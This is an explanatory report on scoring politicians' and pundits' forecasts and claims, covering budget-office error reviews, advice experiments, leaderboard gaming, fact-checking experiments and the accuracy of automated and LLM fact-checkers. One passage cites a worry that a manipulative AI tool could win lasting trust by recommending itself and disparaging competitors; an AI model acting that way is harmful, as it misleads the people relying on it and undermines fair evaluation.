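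In a 2026 book using the same data, Schneider and Thomson find that governing parties, especially those on the left, keep fewer promises when their country is more exposed to the world economy. These parties don't compensate by making fewer promises. Schneider and Thomson suggest that some parties don't foresee the obstacles, while others accept the risk because ambitious promises win votes.

### Budget offices that publish their own errors

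Some official forecasters already score their own forecasts. Every year CBO compares its budget projections with actual results. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, CBO (2026) found that in June 2024 it had underestimated revenue by $334 billion, or 6%, and spending by $121 billion, or 2%. The revenue error was about average for its projections since 1983.

CBO's projections are conditional forecasts, because the law forbids it to predict changes in the law. Before measuring its errors, CBO adjusts the old projection for the estimated effects of laws that Congress passed later. It doesn't adjust for most changes the president makes without Congress, since their effects can be hard to separate from other causes, so those effects count as errors. For example, CBO had projected customs revenue of $76 billion for 2025, but the government collected $195 billion after Trump raised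 tariffs.

Counting the tariffs can reverse the direction of an error. The actual deficit was $101 billion smaller than CBO projected in January 2025, so CBO looks too pessimistic. Without customs duties, the deficit was $13 billion larger than projected, so CBO looks slightly too optimistic. Publishing both figures, as CBO does, seems the best solution.

Publishing errors also exposes forecasters to criticism. An opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2026) used CBO's report to argue that its forecasts "are almost always wrong" and that Congress should be very sceptical of them. Any forecast of a $5 trillion total is almost certain to be wrong by some amount, so it is more useful to compare CBO's errors with those of other forecasters. An office that hid its errors would have avoided this criticism, but its forecasts would have been no more accurate.

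CBO also publishes ranges, which allow a test of calibration. CBO (2026) gives a roughly two-thirds chance that unemployment in 2026 will be between 3.9% and 5.4%, and gives ranges with the same probability for inflation and the interest rate on ten-year government debt. But even if only half of outcomes fell within the ranges, a scorer would need about 65 ranges to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem. At three a year, that would take more than two decades, and in practice longer, because inflation and interest rates move together.

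In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the financial year 2024–25. In March 2024 the OBR had expected the government to borrow £87 billion that year, but it borrowed £152 billion. GB News called the difference an "OBR blunder" in the headline of *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought* (Sledge, 2026).

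The OBR divides each gap between forecast and outcome into later policy changes, changes in the economy, reclassifications in the official statistics, and an unexplained remainder. Spending was £64 billion above forecast, of which £26 billion came from policies announced after the forecast. The OBR couldn't have included those policies because it has to assume that the government will follow its stated plans.

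Receipts were almost exactly as forecast, but only because two errors of about £20 billion each cancelled out. Higher earnings and prices brought in more tax than expected, while the unexplained remainder lowered receipts. When the OBR's figures for spending and receipts are added together, later policy accounts for about £25 billion of the extra borrowing, the unexplained remainder for about £39 billion, and changes in the economy for almost none. It is unfair to blame the forecasters for the £25 billion, but the £39 billion, more than half of the gap, is an ordinary forecasting error.

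The OBR also compares itself with the median of outside forecasters, whose forecasts date from about a month before its own:

| | OBR, early 2023 | Outside, early 2023 | OBR, early 2024 | Outside, early 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth in 2024 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Inflation in 2024 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Borrowing in 2024–25, share of GDP | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 5.2% |

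The outside forecasters were closer than the OBR in four of the six comparisons, and much closer on inflation two years ahead. They could guess at future policy, but they missed the rise in borrowing by about as much as the OBR did. All six comparisons concern a single year, so they show little about which forecaster is better in general.

Revisions to official statistics also make forecasts harder to grade. The OBR's March 2024 forecast for government debt was £12 billion too low in cash terms, but 5.5 percentage points too high as a share of GDP (the total value of what the economy produces), largely because statisticians later raised their estimate of the economy's size.

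### Optimism in government forecasts

Governments that make their own forecasts tend to be too optimistic. The White House publishes a comparison of its two-year growth forecasts since 2002 with those of CBO and the Blue Chip panel of private forecasters. Administrations overestimated annual growth by an average of 1.0 percentage point, while CBO and the Blue Chip panel each overestimated it by 0.4 points.

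Ignoring direction, the average error was 1.1 points for the administrations and 0.8 for CBO and Blue Chip. The administrations' average error was still 1.0 points when overestimates and underestimates were allowed to offset each other, so overestimates made up about 95% of their total error by size, compared with 75% for the other two. On inflation over the same horizon, the administrations' forecasts were slightly less biased than the others.

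The White House says the errors in its growth forecasts arise partly because it assumes that Congress will enact the president's proposals. That is probably true, but the administration also decides how much growth to expect from those proposals.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, Frankel (2011) found that official forecasts from 33 countries were too optimistic on average. The bias was larger during booms, and larger three years ahead than one. According to Frankel's averages, charted in de Rugy's *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, governments overestimated their budget balances by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Frankel argues that this optimism helps explain excessive deficits, because a government that expects a boom to last sees no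 need to save.

Fiscal rules can make the bias worse. Euro countries were supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, but a government could appear to comply by forecasting 2.9%, without making any cuts. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most of the countries that exceeded the limit kept forecasting, every year until the crisis of 2010, that they would soon be back under it.

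Frankel thinks Chile may have found a solution. Since 2000, independent panels of experts there have estimated the long-run trends on which the budget depends, and official forecasts have not been too optimistic, even in booms. Chile is only one country, but CBO's smaller bias also suggests that independence helps. It doesn't prevent large errors, as the OBR's record for 2024–25 shows.

### What a minister's scorecard could contain

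A fair scorecard for a minister could have separate sections for dated numerical forecasts, pledges, and the predicted effects of policies that became law. Each entry needs an independent forecast from the same time for comparison. The sections shouldn't be combined into one number, because a minister can keep every promise and still predict inflation badly.

The White House's forecast that the economy would grow by 3.5% during 2026 is a good candidate for the numerical section. It dates from November 2025, when the latest forecasts were 2.2% from CBO and 1.8% from Blue Chip. If growth is above 2.85%, the White House will have been closer than CBO. If Congress rejected its proposals, the White House could object that its forecast no longer applied. To prevent this, governments could publish one forecast that assumes their proposals are enacted and another that assumes they are not. The difference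 between the two would also show how much growth they expected from their policies.

The rule for settling each numerical forecast has to name a specific statistical release, because statisticians revise their estimates. In late January 2026, Trump told the World Economic Forum that growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 "is projected to be 5.4%". KVIA compared this with the first official estimate, 1.4%, published in February. A later estimate was 0.5%. The forecast was wrong by either estimate, and it would have deserved little credit even if it had been right, because the quarter was already over when he spoke.

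Officials can also stop publishing forecasts, so the scorecard should record missing ones. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, forecast 5% growth in 2027, according to the economics blog Econbrowser. But Econbrowser's *The Blackest Black Box Mid-Session Review Ever* found no new economic forecast in the administration's summer budget update, where one would normally appear. The scorecard should therefore list Hassett's forecast under his own name, beside that spring's surveys of economists.

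For a pledge, the independent forecast would be the chance outsiders gave of it being kept when the politician made it. Keeping a promise that everyone expected to fail is a bigger achievement than renewing a popular benefit. Prediction markets cover a few prominent pledges, and an AI forecaster could cover the rest if the scorer ran it on the day each pledge was made. The scorecard should also record whether the politician could keep the pledge alone or needed a parliament, a coalition partner or a foreign government.

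Predictions about the effects of policies are the hardest to score. The *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, comes close to a working example. It follows the projections that President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers released before Congress passed his 2025 tax and spending law. The Council had not published the numbers behind its charts, so CRFB measured the charts by hand.

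The Council projected growth of about 4% a year from 2025 to 2028 and a deficit of $1.6 trillion in fiscal 2025. That fiscal year, growth was about 2.2% and the deficit was $1.8 trillion. This is a poor start, but the law had been in force for less than three months when the year ended. The projections also assumed tariffs that the Supreme Court later ruled illegal, so the Council could argue that one of its conditions wasn't met. CRFB warns that whether the projections come true doesn't necessarily show how good they were, since many other things affect growth and deficits.

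The tracker's main weakness is its baseline. It compares the Council's projections with a CBO forecast from February 2026, more than half a year later, when CBO knew that the law had passed and how the economy had done since. A fairer baseline would be a private forecast from mid-2025 that assumed the law would pass.

Even a perfect baseline wouldn't isolate a policy's effect. In October 2024 the OBR forecast that the British economy would grow by 2% in 2025, including a boost from the new government's budget. The economy grew by 1.4%, and the shortfall was about the size of the boost the OBR had expected from higher demand. The OBR says it can't yet tell whether the budget did less than expected or the economy was weaker to begin with. A scorecard can grade the forecast of total growth, but for the budget's effect it should give a range of independent estimates and leave the grade open.

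Some ministers will have very few entries. A British chancellor relies on the OBR's forecasts, so a scorer should attribute the hits and misses to the OBR and grade the chancellor mainly on pledges and on claims about particular policies. Ministers may also leave office long before a five-year forecast comes due, so the scorer has to keep their records open and note which policies their successors changed.

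## How audiences and speakers respond to being scored or checked

A scorecard might lead readers to stop trusting pundits with bad records, or lead pundits to be more careful. The evidence on readers comes from the laboratory, because nobody seems to have run a field trial that shows a pundit's scorecard to only part of an audience. The best evidence on speakers comes from two field experiments on politicians' factual claims, not pundits' predictions.

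### Confident advisers and their records

People tend to believe a confident speaker until they learn that the speaker has been wrong, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In an experiment that the British Psychological Society describes, participants heard invented testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

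In a follow-up by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, participants chose between two opposing witnesses. They preferred well-calibrated witnesses, meaning those whose confidence matched their accuracy. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. If audiences judge pundits this way, a scorecard would hurt overconfident pundits most. But the experimenters told participants about the witnesses' mistakes, while newspaper readers usually have to discover a columnist's mistakes themselves.

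Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how an adviser's confidence and accuracy affect whether people follow the advice. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After a first guess, each participant received an estimate from a fictional adviser and could revise the guess. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong five times in a row. Accurate guesses earned tickets in a lottery for $100. One group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, another could give up a lottery ticket to find out, and a third could not find out.

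The table shows how far participants moved, on average, from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| Costs one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |
| Unavailable | 93% | 60% |

When participants got free feedback, advisers' accuracy mattered far more than their confidence, and the difference between confident and unconfident advisers could easily be chance. Participants moved 82% of the way towards accurate advisers and 53% towards inaccurate ones. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Without feedback, they couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones and followed the confident ones.

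Most existing scorecards resemble the middle row, because readers have to look up the pundit themselves. Only 44% of the participants who could buy feedback bought any. The share was 53% among those with an unconfident adviser and 35% among those with a confident one, so people were less likely to check the advisers who most needed checking. The price was high, since a perfect answer earned only two tickets. Looking up a pundit on a website is a much smaller sacrifice, but a newspaper reader also gains much less than a participant did from being right, for example about next year's inflation.

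A bad record also reduced advisers' influence without eliminating it. In an earlier experiment with 184 people, Sah and colleagues showed participants an adviser's five wrong estimates in a row, then gave them more estimates from the same adviser. Participants still moved their own estimates 54% of the way towards the adviser's, compared with 84% for advisers who had been right. This was reasonable because they knew the advisers had more information, having seen full-body photographs. Pundits also usually know more than their readers, so readers of a bad scorecard might trust a pundit somewhat less without ignoring what he says.

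Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had advisers sell their estimates and found that overconfidence helped sales and that competition between advisers increased overconfidence. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reposts a New Scientist report on what appears to be the same research. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was before choosing one, and the advisers' answers became increasingly precise as the game went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but the appeal of confidence outweighed this. The escalation disappeared when each buyer could only accept or reject one adviser. Pundits also compete for customers, most of whom never see a record of the pundits' accuracy.

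For *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (2026), Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova asked 307 people to guess the colour of a ball from a jar in which six or seven of the ten balls were green. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right half the time. Since green was more likely, an adviser that said "blue" was slightly more likely to be defective than perfect. Participants mostly followed the advice, but about half of them didn't change their opinion of the adviser, whatever it said.

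With six green balls, the chance that an adviser who says "blue" is perfect is 44% instead of 50%, so ignoring the clue is a small mistake. The participants never saw a track record, so the experiment can't show that people ignore track records. It suggests that people don't infer an adviser's quality from subtle clues, which is a reason for someone else to measure that quality and show them the results.

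Participants in these games had no loyalty to the adviser of the kind a voter or longtime listener might have. Loyalty probably weakens the effect of a bad record but may not eliminate it, since *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies in which fact-checks about abortion lowered people's opinions of politicians who had spread misinformation.

### Why a leaderboard rewards bluffing

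A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but a pundit who wants to top a published table cares about rank. Suppose a site ranks commentators by their average Brier scores on five questions that are effectively coin flips. An honest commentator says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A bluffer picks a side at random with claimed certainty, scoring 0 on each question he gets right and 1 on each he gets wrong.

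The bluffer's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest commentator's. But a bluffer with at most one miss scores 0.2 or lower and finishes ahead. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of hits and misses, one has no misses and five have exactly one, so this happens 6 times in 32, or 19% of the time. If ten bluffers guess independently, the chance that at least one beats the honest commentator is 1 − (26/32)¹⁰, or 87%.

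More questions help a lot, though less when there are many bluffers:

| Coin-flip questions | One bluffer beats 0.25 | At least one of 10 does | At least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 87% | Almost certain |
| 20 | 0.6% | 6% | 45% |
| 50 | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

Milder exaggeration is harder to stop. Suppose two commentators both know that each of five independent events has a 70% chance of happening. One says 70% each time and the other says 80%. The exaggerator has a slightly worse expected score, 0.22 against 0.21, but she beats her honest rival whenever at most one of the events fails to happen, which is 53% of the time.

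Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler reached a similar conclusion with a game-theory model in 2007. According to LeCompte's summary for investors, forecasters in the model who are rewarded for beating each other rationally state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Concern for reputation can also push experts towards the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, modelled an expert who wants to seem well informed. In their model, others judge the expert by comparing the report with the outcome. The expert typically doesn't want to report truthfully and can credibly convey only part of what they know.

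For example, suppose everyone gives a governor an 80% chance of re-election, but a columnist has a source, right 70% of the time, who says the governor will lose. Combining the two gives the governor a 63% chance of winning. A columnist who wants to be right will still predict a win, and readers will never learn about the source. Scorecards that count correct predictions encourage this. If columnists instead give probabilities, graded with a proper scoring rule, this one has a reason to say 63%.

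People are more honest than these models predict. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested the theory in a laboratory and found that many participants reported truthfully even when it didn't pay. The people judging them put too much weight on whether a report turned out to be accurate, much as the public would have done if the candidate Nate Silver gave an 80% chance of winning in 2012 had lost.

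A site can reduce bluffing by requiring a minimum number of graded predictions, publishing margins of error, and sorting people into broad groups instead of naming a winner. If it offers a prize, it can award lottery tickets according to a proper scoring rule, as Sah and colleagues did. Each extra ticket adds about the same chance of winning, so contestants have little reason to gamble on an extreme score. But ranking first would still bring publicity, which a pundit may want more than $100.

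### Warning letters to American legislators

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, ran the first field experiment on whether the threat of fact-checking changes politicians' behavior. Before the November 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 legislators from nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner into three groups. One group received three letters between August and October that reminded them of PolitiFact's presence, described the damage a bad rating could do, and included two examples of its worst rating, "pants on fire". Another group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. The third group received no letters.

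Nyhan and Reifler then counted the legislators who, by election day, had received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse or had their accuracy questioned in the press. They found 5 among the roughly 390 who got the warning (1.3%) and 22 among the roughly 780 others (2.8%). The innocuous letters made no significant difference, so the threat seems to have mattered more than knowing that someone was watching.

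A fall of more than half is large, but it is based on only 27 legislators. The p-value was 0.028 in a one-sided test, which counts only a reduction as evidence. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If two more of the warned legislators had been caught, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.13.

The experiment also measured criticism of legislators rather than their accuracy, and few people check state legislators. PolitiFact's partners rated only 26 of the 1,169 during the campaign. The data therefore don't fully support the headline of Good Authority's *When threatened with fact-checking, politicians really will lie less often*. The warned legislators got as much press coverage as the others, so they don't seem to have spoken less, but Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that they may have made fewer specific claims. If a legislator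 had replaced a false number with a vague complaint, the experiment would have counted that as a success.

### Fact-checking Italian members of parliament

In *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2026), Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio came much closer to measuring what politicians say. For 16 weeks in 2021, they collected every statement that the main news agencies reported from 55 middle-ranking Italian members of parliament. Software picked out the checkable statements, and Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, identified which were incorrect.

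Each week for ten weeks, the researchers randomly chose one politician who had said something incorrect the week before, and then one of that person's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check the following Monday and tagged the politician in two tweets. The researchers also advertised a video of each fact-check on websites and social media in the two postcodes around parliament, so that the other politicians would know about the fact-checking. Ten politicians were fact-checked and 45 were not.

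Before the fact-checks, the ten politicians had made an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. Afterwards they made 0.38 fewer a week than the comparison group's trend implied, and the effect lasted as long as eight weeks. The number of correct statements barely changed. The total number of statements fell by about 6.5 a week from 52, although this estimate is less certain. Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that politicians stopped making some incorrect statements and replaced others with claims that nobody can verify.

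Part of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the researchers picked politicians who had just said something false, and people tend to do better after an unusually bad week. When Mattozzi and colleagues compared the ten only with others who had also just made an incorrect statement, the reduction shrank to 0.27 a week, or about 40% of the starting level, which seems the fairer estimate. They also reran the analysis 1,100 times, pretending each time that the fact-checks had gone to other eligible politicians, and never got a reduction as large as the real one.

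The sample is tiny. The baseline comes from about 20 incorrect statements that ten politicians made over three weeks. A pilot and a separate study without randomisation bring the number of fact-checked politicians to 20, and the effect appears there too.

Colleagues of the fact-checked politicians did not become more accurate, even those in the same party or on the same committee. This suggests that being checked personally affects politicians' accuracy more than knowing that fact-checkers exist, so checking a few politicians as an example probably won't discipline the rest. This favours automation, because only software could cheaply check every member of a parliament every week. But politicians might care less about frequent automated verdicts than about rare ones from a respected organisation.

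Politicians who had already received a bad fact-check in the previous year reacted at least as strongly as the rest. Mattozzi and colleagues take this as a sign that each further fact-check hurts a politician more than the last, perhaps because voters or party leaders lose patience. Their interpretation is a guess, because the comparison splits only ten politicians into two groups.

Neither experiment included national leaders such as presidents or prime ministers. Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators partly because a single bad story makes up a larger share of their press coverage. They quote a presidential candidate's pollster who said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers".

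### Other ways to escape a bad score

Of the ways to avoid being checked, pundits are most likely to copy the Italian politicians' shift to vaguer statements. Publishing the share of each person's statements that are specific enough to check, as MissedTakes does, would probably detect very little of this shift. Only 3.3% of the ten politicians' statements were checkable to begin with, and the estimated changes would have lowered that to 2.9%. Normal weekly variation in a single politician's record would hide such a small drop. The share is more useful for comparing two pundits who cover the same subject, if one of them is specific three times as often.

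Graders can penalise vague predictions directly by averaging the scores of their plausible readings. This works better on predictions that they can interpret, but it has no effect on columnists who stop making predictions.

It is hard to penalize pundits fairly for not making predictions. If the scorer subtracts a baseline's score, a pundit who makes no predictions gets zero, which is better than the score of one who does slightly worse than the baseline. That may be acceptable, because readers lose little when people who can't beat the baseline stop forecasting. A bigger problem is pundits who stop while they are ahead. If people guessing on coin flips each stopped as soon as they had more hits than misses, 75% would have winning records within ten predictions. Requiring a minimum number of predictions prevents most of this, and showing the date of the last graded prediction lets readers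 see who stopped after a lucky start.

Safe predictions earn almost no points once a baseline is subtracted, but a pundit can still gain points when the baseline is out of date, for instance by "predicting" an appointment an hour after a colleague hears about it. The scorer therefore needs to know the baseline's time as well as its date.

Copying posts as they appear protects against deletion only if the scorer was already following the account. Otherwise, someone can open 32 anonymous accounts, have each predict a different combination of outcomes for the same five yes-or-no events, and delete the 31 that get something wrong, leaving one with a perfect record. A scorer should therefore count only predictions made after an account joins the scorecard, though this also discards the genuine early successes of unknown forecasters.

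The most worrying strategy is to build a good record honestly and then use it to make one misleading claim believable. Suppose a commentator with 200 graded predictions and an average Brier score of 0.15 announces with 95% confidence that a bank will fail, knowing that it won't. The false alarm scores 0.90 but raises the average only to 0.154, even though it does more harm than any of the other predictions.

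Scorers could give more weight to predictions with large audiences or high stakes. If the bank prediction counted as 50 ordinary ones, the average would double to 0.30. Scorers would have to set the weights before the outcome is known, or they could worsen the score of anyone they disliked by declaring that person's worst miss important. The penalty would still arrive after depositors had panicked. Displaying a person's most confident misses beside the average is simpler and leaves less to the scorer's judgement, but it has the same delay.

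The value of a good reputation mostly prevents this. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment in which leaders recommended investments to followers, and found that leaders gave up potentially profitable recommendations to protect their credibility. That restraint depends on expecting to need the credibility later. A commentator who is close to retirement, or who has bet heavily against the bank, has less reason to hold back.

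### Trust in the grader

People who receive bad grades and their supporters often attack the grader. When PolitiFact rated a report by the MSNBC host Rachel Maddow "half true", she criticised it heavily, according to International Business Times. Publishers of scorecards can expect the same from every side, since a scorecard judges the person as well as single statements.

Some of the suspicion is justified. Research by Louis-Sidois, cited by Mattozzi and colleagues, found that the six main French fact-checkers with ties to media organisations were less likely to check people who shared their ideology and more likely to agree with them. In the United States, *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 35,014 fact-checked statements from Snopes and PolitiFact and reported asymmetries in the two organisations' selection of false statements about politicians.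 These asymmetries don't prove bias, because some politicians may attract more false statements than others.

Trying to look balanced can also distort a fact-checker's results. Pagella Politica says it normally avoids concentrating too much on one politician or party. But if one party makes twice as many false claims as another, a fact-checker who gives both equal attention will hide the difference. Selecting statements at random, as in the Italian experiment, addresses both complaints. Anyone can verify the selection if the grader publishes the full list of statements and explains how it drew from them.

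Rival scorecards will probably appear anyway. Tetlock expected partisan imitations in 2005, and software has since made them cheap to build. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* notes that building a good misinformation tracker used to require editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI takes over development, the main requirement becomes computing power, which anyone can buy. Forethought worries more that a mediocre or manipulative tool could win people's trust early and keep it, partly by recommending itself and disparaging its competitors.

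*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) concluded from an experiment with 216 people that partisan fact-checkers can correct false beliefs. Some people may distrust software less than they distrust journalists. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) found that AI fact-checks were better than traditional ones at discouraging Republicans from sharing other Republicans' false claims.

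Besides auditable methods, Forethought recommends that tools be developed by organisations whose incentives match the public interest. Since such organisations often lack money, it suggests they could test other people's tools instead of building their own. One cheap test would be to give competing scorecards the same 100 random statements and publish every disagreement. If a conservative and a liberal scorecard agreed on 90 of them, readers could look at the other ten and decide for themselves. This wouldn't reveal mistakes that both scorecards made, and it would persuade only people willing to read the ten disputes, though a journalist could read them on everybody else's behalf.

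### Lawsuits

A publisher who says a named person is usually wrong can face a defamation claim, and the risk varies by country. In the United States, public figures have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which most pundits and politicians would find difficult. In England, a claimant has to show serious harm to their reputation, but a publisher who defends a statement as true has to prove that it is. English law also protects honest opinions if the publisher indicates what they are based on.

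Publishing the quotation, the rule and the evidence beside each grade therefore helps in court as well as with readers. The wording "This prediction did not come true by the stated date" is also much easier to defend than "he lied", which requires evidence of what the speaker believed.

Automation increases the legal risk. A tracker that publishes 10,000 verdicts with a 5% error rate makes about 500 false statements about people's records, and an operator who has measured that rate can't claim to be unaware of it. The operator could have a person review damaging verdicts before publication and could offer a simple way to appeal. Neither step protects a small operator from the cost of defending a case it would eventually win, so a rich pundit with a weak claim might still get a bad score removed. An operator with insurance or the backing of a university would be harder to intimidate.

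### Readers who defer to the score

Even an accurate and trusted scorecard could do harm if everyone defers to the top scorers. Suppose ten analysts study the same question and make independent errors. The best has an error variance of 1, and the other nine each have a variance of 2. If the nine repeat the best analyst's forecast, the average of the ten forecasts still has an error variance of 1. If they give their own views instead, the simple average has a variance of (1 + 9 × 2)/100, or 0.19, so its typical error is less than half as large. Real analysts read the same news and share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but copying would still lose whatever the nine know that the best analyst doesn't.

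A scorer could discourage copying by using the leader's published forecast as the baseline for everyone who speaks later, so that a columnist who only repeated it would get no points.

A good score in one subject is also weak evidence of skill in another. Someone who has been right about 200 elections may not understand pandemics, and a record on questions that close within a year can't establish skill at predicting the next thirty years. Separate scores for each subject and time horizon would help, but each would be based on a smaller sample. When there is no relevant record, readers have to judge the arguments, and Forethought worries that people who rely on AI tools will gradually get worse at this.

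The worry applies mostly to people who have their own information or expertise to contribute. A voter with ten minutes would probably do better trusting a specialist with a long, relevant and well-calibrated record than trying to settle a dispute between economists.

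## How automated fact-checking works and how accurate it is

In 2022 people spread a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Their salaries hadn't changed since 2009, but the 2022 spending bill did increase their office budgets. To check this claim, a program has to pick it out of everything people say, see whether anyone has already checked it, look for evidence, decide what the evidence shows, and explain the verdict.

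### From a sentence to a verdict

Most sentences in a speech or podcast aren't worth checking, so a fact-checking program starts by filtering them. Full Fact uses a language model to label sentences by type and discards the types that fact-checkers rarely want, which cuts hundreds of thousands of claims to tens of thousands. Such a filter should easily pass "Members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay raise", because it contains a number and specifies who did what. It would probably drop "They looked after themselves again, didn't they?", even though that makes much the same accusation.

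The program then compares the claim with published fact-checks. This saves a lot of work because people repeat misleading claims after fact-checkers have dealt with them. Matching by meaning also catches rewordings, but it can pair claims that differ in one crucial detail. For *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) built an algorithm to find claims that both PolitiFact and the fact-checking site Snopes had covered. It paired "Five people died during the Jan. 6, 2021, U.S. Capitol riot", which Snopes rated true, with a claim that only one person died that day, which PolitiFact rated false. Copying the verdict from one claim to the other would be a mistake. Verdicts can also go out of date. If Congress later did vote for a 21% raise, the new claim would still match the old fact-check word for word.

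If there is no match, the program has to search for evidence. For the pay claim it needs the official salary figures and the spending bill, but a web search may mostly return pages that repeat the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the search matters by giving a small open model 293 claims from standard test sets. When the model searched small collections of relevant passages, one search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the model had to search about twenty million Wikipedia passages or, for each real-world claim, a full archive of web pages.

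The system can reach the wrong verdict even with the right evidence. In the easy version of the test, it wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, and for 33 of them the model had all the evidence it needed. In 15 of these 33 cases, the model gave no definite verdict. In the other 18 it gave one, but the system's own validation rules overturned it. One claim said that Labor Day could not honour workers' contributions to the country. The model found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions and correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the validation rules changed the answer to "not enough information".

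Finally, the program writes an explanation. For the pay claim, a good one would mention both the frozen salaries and the bigger office budgets, so readers could see where the claim came from. But a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is right, or even that the model used that reasoning to reach it. In the Labor Day case, the program gave a correct explanation with the wrong verdict. Links to the evidence are more useful if readers open them.

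### From ClaimBuster to chatbots

Early systems handled only some of these steps well. ClaimBuster began as a tool for spotting claims worth checking, and its developers presented it in 2017 as the first system to cover the whole process. Slashdot's *Best AI Fact-Checking Tools of 2026* (2026) still lists it, mainly as a tool for journalists.

Duke University's Squash, an experiment from the late 2010s, tried to fact-check live debates and speeches. It transcribed what politicians said, looked for an earlier fact-check that matched and displayed it on the screen. Squash relied on ClaimReview, a standard set of tags that fact-checkers add to their articles so that search engines can find them. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which helped create the tags, called their usefulness for automation an unintended consequence. Squash often showed irrelevant fact-checks, and many statements had no earlier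 fact-check to match.

Researchers measured progress with shared test sets. In FEVER (2018), a program has to label claims derived from Wikipedia as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The claims are artificial, and all the evidence comes from Wikipedia. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) addresses both limits by using 4,568 real claims that 50 organisations had checked, with evidence from the web. It also adds a label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

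AVeriTeC became a competition in which a verdict counts only if the program also finds good enough evidence. The winner scored 63% in 2024, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 winner scored only 33%, according to *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025). The score fell because the organisers changed how they judged evidence and began requiring openly available models that took no more than about a minute per claim, not because the technology had got worse. The new evidence rule also changed the ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reprints results in which the 2025 winner beat a system called EFC by 0.33 to 0.20 under the new rule, but would have lost by 0.41 to 0.49 under the old one.

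LLMs with web search can do all the steps after spotting the claim, and anyone with a chatbot can use one. They are also cheap. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that checks a claim paired with an image for about 1.3 cents. The system came third in a competition where the winner scored 55%, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

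### How accurate LLMs are

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could reproduce PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "true" to "pants on fire". The score, macro F1, gives each rating equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. Models without search or special reasoning abilities scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but Google's Gemini 2.0 models scored lower with it and hardly ever cited a source.

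The biggest and most consistent gains came from giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which raised GPT-4o's score to 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was nearly always among those supplied, so the models mostly had to recognise the claim and copy the answer. Search results had a similar problem, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article whose verdict it was supposed to reproduce. The study therefore shows that LLMs are good at matching claims to earlier fact-checks, but it provides much less evidence about how they handle claims that nobody has checked.

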